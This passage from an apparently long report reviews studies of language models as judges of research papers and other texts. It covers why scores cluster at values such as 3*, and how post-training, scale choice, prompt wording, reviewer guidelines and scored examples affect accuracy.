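Repeated runs support the same conclusion. A raw language model learns to predict how often each token follows a given text. If it had learned how experts grade and sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its scores would not collapse onto one value. For an ordinary article in the example above, it would give 3* a probability of about 0.56, 4* about 0.27 and 2* about 0.17. Over a whole set of articles, its scores would match the human histogram, with 52% at 3*. Two runs on the same ordinary article would give different scores 59% of the time, or 39% at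 a temperature of 0.5.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* found that Gemma 3 changed its score between runs at most 5.4% of the time with any type of prompt that produced only whole stars. Its score distribution for each paper is therefore far narrower than its accuracy justifies. It acts like a judge who repeats a single best guess, which is reasonable if the user wants one answer but hides how close the alternatives were. The switch from predicting many possible scores to giving one probably comes from post-training, the instruction tuning and preference tuning that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

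### Scores before and after post-training

Earlier research had found that post-training makes models' output less varied. To test whether it also causes numerical bias, Sato and colleagues compared four small models before and after post-training. They asked each version to rate 1,000 translations in each of seven language pairs, as well as corrections of grammatical errors in one English and two Japanese datasets. Each version rated every item ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and they averaged the usable answers to get the item's score.

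The English–German translations showed the strongest effect:

| Model | Kurtosis, raw | Kurtosis, tuned | Correlation with human scores, raw | Correlation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The paper's main table lists a kurtosis of 21.05 for the tuned Qwen model, the same as Llama's, but two later tables list 4.21. The 21.05 is probably a copying error.

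The tuned models' scores clustered around 8. Llama is perhaps the clearest example, because its raw and tuned versions performed about equally well as judges, but tuning raised the kurtosis of its scores eightfold. On this language pair, tuning removed most of the correlation between Gemma's scores and the human scores.

Elsewhere the results were mixed. Kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset for grammar correction, but in only 15 of 28 for translation. In translation, it rose in all seven language pairs for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one (English–German) for Qwen. The effect of post-training on clustering therefore depends heavily on the model, which counts against any claim that tuning in itself causes clustering.

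Translations from Nepali and Sinhala were the clearest exceptions. Kurtosis fell for every tuned model except Gemma, whose kurtosis stayed below 2. Sato and colleagues suggest that tuning had less influence on how the models scored these languages because they were rare in the tuning data, but results in their appendix make this doubtful. In a third task, rating word difficulty, kurtosis rose for all four models in Sinhala, from 2.22 to 18.41 for Llama. It fell for three of the four in English, which is surely the best represented language.

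The comparison between raw and tuned models is also open to objection, because raw models follow instructions badly and their varied scores may be partly random, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging ten answers makes the problem worse. If a raw model's answers vary every time, the averages form a smooth bell curve with a kurtosis near zero, whichever numbers it gives most often. But a tuned model that answers 8 ten times has an average of exactly 8. Part of the rise in kurtosis may therefore reflect steadier answers rather than a new tendency to answer 8.

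The objection is convincing for raw Mistral, whose scores for grammar corrections had almost no correlation with human scores. It is weaker for raw Qwen, which reached a correlation of 0.74 on translations from Romanian, so it was clearly not guessing.

Tuning usually made the models better judges. The tuned version had the higher correlation in 24 of 28 translation cases and eight of 12 grammar correction cases. All four translation exceptions were Gemma's. Using a raw model to avoid the clustering would therefore usually produce worse judgments.

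Sato and colleagues found that high kurtosis went with low accuracy in both translation and grammar correction, and took this as a sign that numerical bias harms evaluation. But caution would produce the same pattern, because a cautious judge should cluster its scores more when it is worse at telling texts apart. In the example with whole stars, the rounded best predictions have a kurtosis of about 7 if the judge's correlation with the experts is 0.4, and more than 400 if it is 0.2. The link between kurtosis and accuracy therefore doesn't show whether clustering made Gemma and Mistral poor judges of translation or resulted from their being poor judges.

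The clustering also depended somewhat on the text. For each translation, the researchers computed the share of the ten answers that matched the model's most frequent score overall. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen, this share tended to be lower when the source and translation were harder for a language model to predict, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.31. A fluent translation may well deserve an 8, so some of the repeated 8s probably reflected the quality of the translations.

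Sato and colleagues could not trace the effect to a particular stage of tuning, because the developers don't disclose all their methods and data. None of the texts in the study were research papers. The study makes it likely that post-training concentrates scores in some models, but it does not show how much of the clustering at 3* comes from post-training.

### When the favourite score is not the favourite number

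The random-number test from *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* can show whether models answer 3 simply because they tend to produce that number. The researchers ran it on five tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 and Prometheus favoured the top of the range, Gemma 2 favoured both ends, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral usually chose 1. Describing the evaluation task first changed these preferences considerably, so models don't seem to favour the same number in every context.

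The models then rated how helpful various chatbot answers were, from 0 to 4. All except Prometheus gave most answers a 3, while the most common human score was 4. Those models had shown little preference for 3 when choosing at random, so number preference, at least as this test measures it, can't explain the 3s.

The researchers blame the models' limited ability, which fits the argument about caution. The human scores became more frequent at each step up to 4, so their average was below 4, perhaps not far from 3. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones would do well to answer 3 to keep its errors small, but 4 to be exactly right as often as possible. The models behaved more like a judge keeping its errors small.

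A pull towards particular numbers is much easier to see on unusual scales. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate answers to test questions and other prompts on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and it gave exactly 7.0 to 58.5% of them. Caution doesn't explain why it would favour 7.0 over 6.9 or 7.1. So caution and the pull towards particular numbers are both real causes, but they are hard to tell apart on a scale of four whole stars, because 3 is a familiar number, the most common human score and the whole number nearest the average.

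### Are the models too kind?

Another common explanation is that developers train assistants to be encouraging. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* suggests that the tuning data may have taught models to be cautiously optimistic in all kinds of evaluations. It presents this as a guess, however, and calls the strong preference for 3* "not yet understood". Langfeldt and colleagues add that people often ask chatbots for help with their drafts, so models may give high scores as positive feedback.

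The written reviews support this for some models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "suitable for publication" in reviews of ICLR papers. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model (94%), compared with 44 of 192 human reviews (23%), even though the model had not been asked for a recommendation. A Qwen model used them in 21 of 50 reviews (42%) and a GPT model in 16 of 50 (32%), both closer to the human rate.

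The ratings differ between models in the same way. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models rate 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Most models rated the papers higher than the human reviewers did, and Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were 1.5 to 2.4 points too high, depending on the conference. But GPT-5.4's ratings were about half a point too low at both ICLR conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini's were too low at all three conferences. So turning a text predictor into an assistant doesn't have to make it lenient.

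Leniency is also only a partial explanation, because it shifts scores upwards without narrowing their spread unless they reach the top of the scale, in which case they would cluster at 4* rather than 3*. Gemma 3's whole-star scores averaged 2.98, slightly below the REF average of 3.10, so the model was not especially lenient, yet its scores still clustered on one value. Leniency may influence which score dominates, but there must be another reason why one does.

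An attempt to make Gemma 3 harsher had a similar result. Asking for the lowest score that an article might get reduced the scores, but the average rank correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.35 for similar prompts without that request. If the model had been detecting weak articles but inflating their scores, the request should have improved the ranking.

### The missing low grades

The complete absence of 1* scores is not necessarily evidence of bias, because a well-informed guesser would also avoid such a rare grade. It is unclear whether the models have learned that low grades are rare. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* considers it unlikely that Gemma 3 uses the published REF results, since the model would have to connect several facts. It may instead have learned from other examples of grading that people seldom give the lowest mark. Nobody seems to have tested this, for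 example by telling a model that a quarter of the articles in a batch are 1* and checking whether it then gives 1* to the right ones.

Another possible explanation is that the article usually doesn't contain the reasons for a low score. Langfeldt and colleagues compared human and LLM reports on the same articles from the Sheffield department. In one case, the human reviewer thought the results might be useful where the study took place but of little interest elsewhere. Gemini 2.0 Flash listed limits to the sample and to how far the findings applied, but still rated the study internationally excellent on the grounds that it dealt with a crucial issue. ChatGPT-4o rated its significance just below world-leading.

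The models identified some of the same weaknesses as the experts but did not reach the same conclusion. Authors present their topics as important, and a model that relies on the text has little reason to disagree. An expert also knows which questions the field has lost interest in. If this explains the difference, telling the model to be strict won't help much, because the instruction doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The explanation is plausible but not established, since it comes from reading the reports for 15 articles.

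### The wording of the REF levels

The definitions of the grades might also push models towards 3*. Almost any competent article in an international journal could be called "recognised internationally", which is enough for 2*, but an abstract can hardly show that an article is "world-leading", as 4* requires. When a model has little information about an article, 3* is therefore the safest choice, because its definition contains both praise and a reservation.

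In the reports that Langfeldt and colleagues read, the models often repeated the language of the score definitions, calling an article "internationally excellent" or not "world-leading", usually without saying what that would mean in practice. Neither term appeared in the human reviews. But a model that had already arrived at 3* would also repeat the definition of 3*, so the wording doesn't show that the definitions caused the score.

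Scores also cluster without the REF's wording. Tuned models' ratings of translations clustered around 8, and when DeepSeek-V3 judged responses to instructions in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), it gave more than half of them a 5. The REF definitions don't force every average to 3, either. In his study of favoured research topics, Thelwall used them for 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. Scores based on titles and abstracts averaged 2.46 for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.69 for Gemma 3. These lower averages may be correct, since universities had not selected the articles as their best work, but there are no human scores to check them against.

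*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* varied only the short request that accompanies each article. It left the system prompt, which contains the REF definitions, unchanged on the grounds that changing it would change the task. The effect of the definitions is therefore untested. A simple, direct test would keep the three criteria, replace the descriptions of the levels with neutral ones, and see whether the spike moves.

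### Would the full text help?

ChatGPT's scores were less spread out when it read whole articles than when it read only titles and abstracts, the opposite of what we would expect if models cluster because abstracts contain too little. In the Sheffield study, no article averaged below 2.89 when either version of ChatGPT read the full text, with or without the references, but the lowest average from titles and abstracts was 2.13. This seems to be partly because ChatGPT criticised abstracts for leaving things out. In one report, it asked for more detail about the sample and data coding, which the full article provided. Gemini 2.0 Flash also used more of the scale on abstracts than on the complete PDFs, where nearly all its answers were 3.

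Thelwall's larger study also found that full texts raised the average score, from 2.46 to 2.61 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.69 to 2.94 for Gemma 3. The average rose in all 15 journals. The gap between the highest and lowest journal averages grew by only about 0.03 points for one model and 0.04 for the other.

This is consistent with the argument about caution, which depends on how well the judge can predict the human scores, not on how many pages it reads. Full texts have not clearly improved the correlations with expert scores, so $R^2$ stays about the same and the best predictions should span as narrow a range as before. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to find the relevant parts of a long document, or may mistake criticisms in the literature review for faults in the article itself, in which case the extra text may add little evidence that the judge can use.

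### Models of 2026

Most of these experiments used older or smaller models, so the clustering they found may not hold for newer ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as reviewers of full papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The study used 300 papers chosen to cover similar topics, of which 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as oral presentations, which the conference grants to few papers. The prompt contained the conference's guidance for reviewers but no scored examples, and the permitted ratings were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

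None of the models gave a single 0 or 10, although the human reviewers used both. Within the remaining four values, they did distinguish between papers:

| Reviewer | Median, rejected | Median, poster | Median, oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones, but none of them separated the orals from the posters. Much of this compression is what we would expect from a cautious judge. Only 224 of the 13,718 submissions that the researchers retrieved were orals, but orals made up a third of the sample. A judge that expected the usual mix of papers would have needed very strong evidence before giving any of them a 10. Gemini's ratings were also too high in every group, which is a separate problem from clustering.

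These results can't show how narrow the score distribution is for each paper, because a median doesn't show the spread of scores and each model reviewed each paper only once. They also can't show what post-training contributed. That would require versions of the same models from before post-training, which their developers have not released, so only the developers can repeat Sato and colleagues' comparison on the strongest commercial models.

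## Choosing the scale, the digits and the wording

Users can decide which numbers a model may answer with, what those numbers mean and how to ask for them, though they cannot undo its post-training. Most of these choices make little difference, but a few make a large one, and the same choice can improve one model's scores and worsen another's.

### How wide a scale

A wider scale may not reduce ties between papers, because a model that can choose from 100 values instead of four may still use only a few of them.

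Sato and colleagues had the tuned versions of their four small models score the same texts on scales of 1–5, 0–9 and 1–100. For corrections of English grammar, the results were:

| Model | Kurtosis, 1–5 | Kurtosis, 0–9 | Kurtosis, 1–100 | Correlation, 1–5 | Correlation, 0–9 | Correlation, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | −0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
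| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The shortest scale had the lowest kurtosis for every model and the best correlation with human scores, alone or tied, for three of the four. But for translations from English to German, moving from 0–9 to 1–100 raised Gemma's correlation from 0.08 to 0.14 and changed the others by 0.02 at most. With 1,000 translations, each correlation has a sampling error of about 0.03, so only Gemma's change is large enough to suggest a real effect, and 0.14 is still poor. Sato and colleagues conclude that users should tune the range for each model and task.

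Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared similar ranges using larger models and new human scores. Twelve graduate students and six models each scored 150 items, 25 from each of six collections that included summaries, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas. They scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three, so only the numerical range differed. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when they differ in level, spread or order. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

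This is weak evidence for 0–5. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scale. On 0–5, GPT-4o reached 0.816 and Mistral 7B 0.596. The best scale also varied between collections. 0–10 did best for chatbot answers and 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, though 25 items are too few to settle either case. The students' scores also changed with the scale, and the students agreed with each other least on 0–10, so the models may not be the only reason for the dip there.

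When Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range, scores from the three scales agreed closely for judgments of toxicity (0.95 on average) but much less for chatbot answers (0.74). Judging research quality is surely more like judging chatbot answers, so a department should not score half its articles from 1 to 4 and the other half from 1 to 10, then merge the lists.

Neither study scored research papers. Without better evidence, the sensible default is the scale the human assessors used, because its levels are defined and its scores can be compared directly with the human ones.

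### Scores that take several tokens

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports skewed distributions in the scores that models gave to summaries. When asked for scores out of 100, the models almost always gave more than 60, so more than half the scale went nearly unused.

Familiarity probably explains part of the clustering. People who rate things out of 100 write 80 or 85 far more often than 83, and a model that learned from their text would tend to do the same. GPT-5-mini's frequent use of 7.0 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 fits this explanation. Gemma 3's use of 2.7 and 3.2 fits it less well, because those numbers are hardly rounder than 2.9, which it never used.

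Long numbers also have a technical drawback. A single digit is one token, but some models split longer numbers into separate digits, and a decimal point usually takes a token of its own. Such a model writes 2.7 in three steps, and the probability of the score is a product:

$$P(2.7) = P(\text{“2”}) \times P(\text{“.”}\mid\text{“2”}) \times P(\text{“7”}\mid\text{“2.”})$$

The model therefore generates the first digit before the second. Suppose its probabilities for one paper are 0.40 for 2.7, 0.05 for 2.8, 0.25 for 3.0 and 0.15 each for 3.1 and 3.2. The most probable score is 2.7. But the scores that begin with 3 have a combined probability of 0.55, so at a temperature of zero the model writes "3" first and ends up with 3.0.

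Reading the token probabilities solves the problem only if it covers every branch. The expected score in this example is about 2.92, but using only the first digit gives 2 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.55 = 2.55, which is lower than any score the model was likely to give. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* describes this source of error in its own probability-based scores for ChatGPT, since OpenAI does not return probabilities for every token of every likely fraction.

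Anyone using token probabilities should therefore choose a scale on which each score is a single token. A scale of 0–9 meets this condition and has more than twice as many values as the REF scale. On a scale of 1–100, if a model splits numbers into digits, an initial "1" could be the whole score or the first digit of 10–19 or 100.

### The order and meaning of the labels

Score definitions can be listed in ascending or descending order, and the labels can be numbers or letters. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests both choices with five judges that rated answers to instructions on a five-point scale. On the largest set of answers, listing the definitions from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores, and using Roman numerals changed 17%.

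These percentages lack a baseline, because a judge may change some of its scores when it gets exactly the same prompt again, even at a temperature of zero. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured that baseline in a harsher test. They kept the definitions but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and then converted each answer back by subtracting it from 6. A judge that went by the definitions would end up with the same scores. The results for summaries include some fairly recent models:

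| Judge | Same score when the normal prompt was repeated | Same score after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |

Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by about four percentage points on summaries and about 15 on chatbot answers rated from 1 to 10. The effect was usually smallest when the judge could check the answer against a source, as when deciding whether a summary contradicts the article, and larger for broad qualities such as coherence and relevance. Research quality is also broad, so reversal might well matter there.

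Reversing the REF scale would also be a simple test of the clustering at 3*. "Internationally excellent" would become 2 and "recognised internationally" would become 3. The clustering would be due to the definition if 95% of Gemma 3's scores moved to 2, and to the number if they stayed at 3.

Unstable scores are not necessarily less accurate. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listing the score definitions from highest to lowest raised the rank correlation with human scores in eight of ten comparisons, though the largest gain was only 0.03. A random order lowered the correlation in seven of ten. Letters and Roman numerals raised it for some judges and lowered it for others. The paper recommends departing from the usual format, for example with a descending order or letter grades, but such small and uneven gains hardly justify doing so without a test.

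Averaging the normal score with the reversed score, converted back to the normal scale, looks more promising. When Kim and colleagues did this, agreement with human ratings of individual answers rose in 13 of 14 cases, by up to 0.04. For Gemma 4 31B on summaries, it rose from 0.394 to 0.408. Asking that model the same question twice could hardly have produced this gain, because it repeated 97.7% of its scores exactly. Averaging requires a second request for every paper.

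*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) offers another way to even out such effects, which is to rotate the list of scores over several requests until each score has appeared equally often in each position. All six of its judges favoured certain positions, though which ones depended on the model.

The order of the criteria also mattered, which is relevant to prompts that ask for originality, significance and rigour before an overall score. Stureborg and colleagues had already found that when a model scores several qualities in one reply, its earlier scores influence its later ones. A 3 for originality may make a 3 for everything else more likely, so the criterion scores are less independent than they seem.

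### Fractions and small changes of wording

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* (Thelwall, December 2025) is the most detailed test of prompt wording on research papers. It compares 58 prompts in 16 groups. Prompts within a group differ only slightly, such as by using "grade", "rate" or "assess" in place of "score". For each prompt, Thelwall averaged Gemma 3's ten answers per article and correlated the averages with his own scores.

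Fifteen of the groups produced scores for every article:

| What the prompt asked for | Scores that changed between runs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A whole-star score "based on its title and abstract" (eight groups) | 0.6–1.4% | 0.17–0.23 |
| The lowest score the article might get | 2.1% | 0.28 |
| "from 1* to 4*" | 2.9% | 0.23 |
| "1* 2* 3* or 4*" | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| "1* 2* 3* or 4* or a fraction" | 4.2% | 0.35 |
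| "1* to 4*" | 5.1% | 0.33 |
| A list that included half-stars | 9.1% | 0.36 |
| "1* 2* 3* or 4* or a value between" | 29.3% | 0.38 |

When the prompt allowed "a value between", Gemma 3 gave 14 to 18 distinct scores instead of two or three. The ranking improved much less, from 0.348 with the plain list of four scores to 0.377. Half-stars added less than 0.01. Gemma 3 gave only whole stars when the prompt said "or a fraction", yet those prompts did about as well as the ones with half-stars.

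The gain may be small because Thelwall had already averaged ten answers, which produces fractions even when every answer is a whole number. Someone who asked Gemma 3 only once might gain more from allowing fractions, since one whole-star score per article leaves nearly all of them tied.

Apparently trivial words had larger effects. Adding "from" to "1* to 4*" was associated with a drop in correlation from 0.33 to 0.23. Prompts that correctly told the model it should judge from the title and abstract had the lowest correlations. Those prompts also differed in other ways, and most added "Just give a score out of" or something similar, so the mention of the abstract may not be the only cause.

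These differences may be due to how often the scores changed between runs. Across the 15 groups in the table, those whose scores changed more often had averages that ranked the articles better, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Some wordings seem to have made Gemma 3 so consistent that averaging ten answers hardly showed whether it was leaning towards a higher or lower score. More variation can't be useful in itself, however, since random answers would vary the most and couldn't rank the articles.

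Prompts that worked well for Gemma 3 tended to work badly for ChatGPT 4.1-mini. Across the 58 prompts, the two models' rank correlations with the human scores were negatively correlated with each other (−0.68). ChatGPT did best with a prompt that mentioned the title and abstract, and prompts that allowed fractions were among its worst. It rarely gave fractional scores even when allowed to, and none of the four prompts with "or a fraction" produced more than 28 of them.

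Part of this reversal could come from the design, because ChatGPT answered each prompt once while Gemma 3 answered ten times. Variation between runs is useful when ten answers are averaged but only adds noise to a single answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation was still −0.60 when Thelwall used ChatGPT's token probabilities to calculate expected scores, which depend much less on chance than a single answer does.

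He also ran the prompts once each on four other models:

| Model | Weakest prompt | Average prompt | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1-mini | 0.322 | 0.400 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.210 | 0.281 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.185 | 0.224 | 0.257 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.027 | 0.186 | 0.403 |
| Magistral | 0.013 | 0.081 | 0.206 |

The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. ChatGPT's weakest prompt did about as well as Qwen3's strongest. Llama 4 Scout was the exception, with scores that were either useless or nearly as good as ChatGPT's, depending on a few words in the prompt. Prompts that worked well for one model seldom worked well for another. The correlation in prompt performance was highest between Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, at 0.52, and was only 0.12 between Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout.

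Copying the best prompt from a published study and using it with a different model would therefore be a mistake. When a proper test is impossible, averaging the scores from several wordings is safer.

### Reviewer guidelines

Conferences write guidelines for their human reviewers, and it seems natural to give them to the model as well. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, had three mid-sized open-weight models rate 1,500 submissions to ICLR 2024 from 1 to 10. They tried the official guidelines of ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers in computational linguistics. The root mean squared errors against the average human ratings were:

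| Guidelines in the prompt | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| ACL Rolling Review | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| ICLR | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| NeurIPS | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| NeurIPS, rewritten as instructions | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |

The NeurIPS text reduced the error most for all three models, possibly because it includes a numbered checklist. Li and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite each set of guidelines as short instructions. The rewritten NeurIPS version, which has no such checklist, lost the whole gain for Qwen3-30B-A3B and most of it for Qwen3-32B. In a review that the researchers reproduce, Qwen3-30B-A3B cites checklist questions by number while criticising a paper for missing code, error bars and a limitations section, and then gives it a 6.

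Every prompt with guidelines also explained what the ratings meant, from 1 for a strong reject to 10 for a strong accept, whereas the prompt without guidelines gave only the range. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these labels rather than the guidelines. The labels can't have been enough on their own, because Qwen3-30B-A3B did slightly worse with the labels and the ACL guidelines than with neither.

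Li and colleagues say that without guidelines, Qwen3-30B-A3B often fell back on the average rating of the dataset as a safe guess. Their own error figures contradict this. If a judge gives every paper the same rating $c$, and the human averages have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \sigma^2 + (c-\mu)^2$$

A judge that always answered with the human mean would have an error of σ, the standard deviation of the human averages. For the same conference, the figures from Qin and colleagues imply that a constant answer has a mean absolute error of about 0.99. If the human averages roughly follow a bell curve, σ is about 1.25 times that error, or 1.24. The model's error of 3.06 was about two and a half times σ.

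The formula also gives an idea of where the judges' ratings were. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean reviewer rating of 5.14 at ICLR 2024 after authors had replied to their reviewers. To have an error of 3.06, a constant judge would have to answer about 7.9 or 2.3, and 2.3 is implausible because models tend to rate papers generously. This is only approximate, since the judges' ratings varied somewhat, but the error is consistent with a spike at 8 and not with one at 5. The same calculation gives 8.8 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 8.5 for Qwen3-32B. The judges' ratings probably did collapse onto a narrow range, but one well above the reviewers' mean.

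Even the best result, an error of 2.07, is worse than the 1.24 that a constant answer of 5.14 would get, and about the same as a judge would get by always answering 6.8. Much of the improvement with the guidelines could therefore come from lower ratings, which a user could also produce by subtracting about a point from each one. Li and colleagues describe the ratings with the NeurIPS guidelines as more spread out and closer to the human ones, but they report no rank correlations, so we don't know how much the ranking improved, if at all. In the study by Qin and colleagues, similar guidance hardly improved the ranking.

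An error of 2 is also large for this kind of decision. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) reports that ratings at ICLR 2026 clustered near the acceptance threshold. If the conference accepted papers solely by average rating, a two-point change by one randomly chosen reviewer would reverse the decision on about 30% of submissions. With about four reviews per paper, that change moves the average by only half a point.

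### Rubrics that add up points

Li and colleagues also tried to build guidelines from human reviews. They sorted reviews into good, middling and bad, using signs such as length and consistency, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn 30 reviews of each kind into a checklist of strengths and flaws. When the models used the checklists as general guidance, two of the three made slightly smaller errors with the checklist from bad reviews than with the one from good reviews. That casts some doubt on the sorting, or on how closely the models followed the checklists.

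In a stricter version, the checklist determined the rating. The model gave the paper one point for each of ten strengths and took one away for each of ten flaws. It then converted the total $t$, which could run from −10 to 10, to the conference scale:

$$\text{rating} = \text{round}\left(\frac{t+10}{20}\times 9 + 1\right)$$

Using a rigid points system raised the error for every model. With the checklist from good reviews, Qwen3-30B-A3B's error was 4.42, compared with 3.22 when it chose the rating freely. With the checklist from bad reviews, its error was 4.28, compared with 3.14. Li and colleagues conclude that a model should judge a paper as a whole and not follow a rigid points system.

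The size of the errors suggests a simpler problem, which is that the ratings are too high. A judge that gave every paper the same rating would need to answer about 9.4 to have an error of 4.42. The points system produces ratings like that when the model is lenient. For example, a paper with nine of the ten strengths and one flaw has a total of 8 and a rating of 9. A lenient model would credit most submissions with most of the strengths, since it is easy to say that a paper addresses an important problem or is clearly written.

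High totals can still put papers in the right order, so the test provides little evidence about whether adding up points helps to rank them. With this method, it is better to rank papers by the total than by the rounded rating, because rounding reduces 21 possible totals to ten ratings. It would also make sense to drop any question that the model answers the same way for nearly every paper, since it has little effect on the ranking.

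### Testing scales and prompts on a pilot set

Since so few of these results carry over between models, users need to run their own trials. A small trial can identify a bad prompt but not the best one. Suppose the scores from two prompts each have a correlation of about 0.4 with the human scores and 0.8 with each other. With 100 papers, the difference between their measured correlations with the human scores has a margin of error of about 0.11. Detecting a true difference of 0.03, roughly the gain from using fractions with Gemma 3, would take about 1,400 papers with human scores. Llama 4 Scout's weakest and strongest prompts, by contrast, would be easy to tell apart.

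Trying many prompts creates a further problem, because the winner will partly be the luckiest. Among ten equally good prompts tested on 100 papers under the same assumptions, the best would appear about 0.06 better than it really is. These limits suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect human scores for at least 100 papers, and preferably several hundred, of the kind that the judge will score. Include weak papers if the real set will contain them. Put half of the papers aside.
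2. Start with the human assessors' scale and definitions. Write one prompt that asks for whole numbers and one that allows values in between. If token probabilities are available, add a 0–9 version.
3. Write two or three wordings of each, including one that mentions the title and abstract and one that doesn't. Add one prompt with the numbers reversed, to see whether the favourite score moves with its definition.
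4. Run every prompt on the first half of the papers, as many times as the final procedure will. Reject any prompt that often fails to produce a score or leaves nearly all the papers tied after averaging.
5. Compare the remaining prompts by rank correlation, using the same papers for all of them. Look at the error only if the scores have to meet a fixed standard, and then compare it with the error of a constant answer.
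6. If one prompt is ahead by more than the margin of error, choose it. Otherwise keep several of the better ones and average their scores, or take the simplest if only one request per paper is affordable.
7. Check the choice once on the papers set aside, and use that result as the estimate of how well the judge works.
8. Record the exact model version, and repeat the trial when it changes.

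## Adding scored examples to the prompt

Besides changing the scale and the wording, a user can show the model some scored papers. Examples can make clear what a 2* article looks like, which a phrase like "recognised internationally" barely conveys. But they also indicate how common each score is. Ten articles drawn at random from REF submissions will mostly be 3* or 4*, and a model shown mostly 3* examples may answer 3* more often.

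### Three biases in GPT-3

The classic experiments on this problem used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 as a raw text predictor. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of the model four sentences from film reviews, each labelled Positive or Negative, and had it label new ones. Half of the new sentences were positive, so an unbiased judge would have used both labels about equally often.

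When one label was more common among the examples, the model used it far more often than the other. This majority-label bias also appeared when the model completed factual statements after seeing four completed ones. Its answer repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer did so only 24.7% of the time.

Recency bias, the tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, could outweigh the most common answer among the examples. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the new sentences negative. Reordering the same examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

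Common-token bias is a preference for words that were frequent in the training text, and it can occur without any examples in the prompt. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a topic more often if the topic's name was more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67. An LLM judge with the same bias would favour numbers that were common in its training text, which might explain GPT-5-mini's frequent 7.0s.

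Adding examples did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy still varied a lot between sets of 16 examples. On the topic task, a single example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9% because the model often repeated that example's label.

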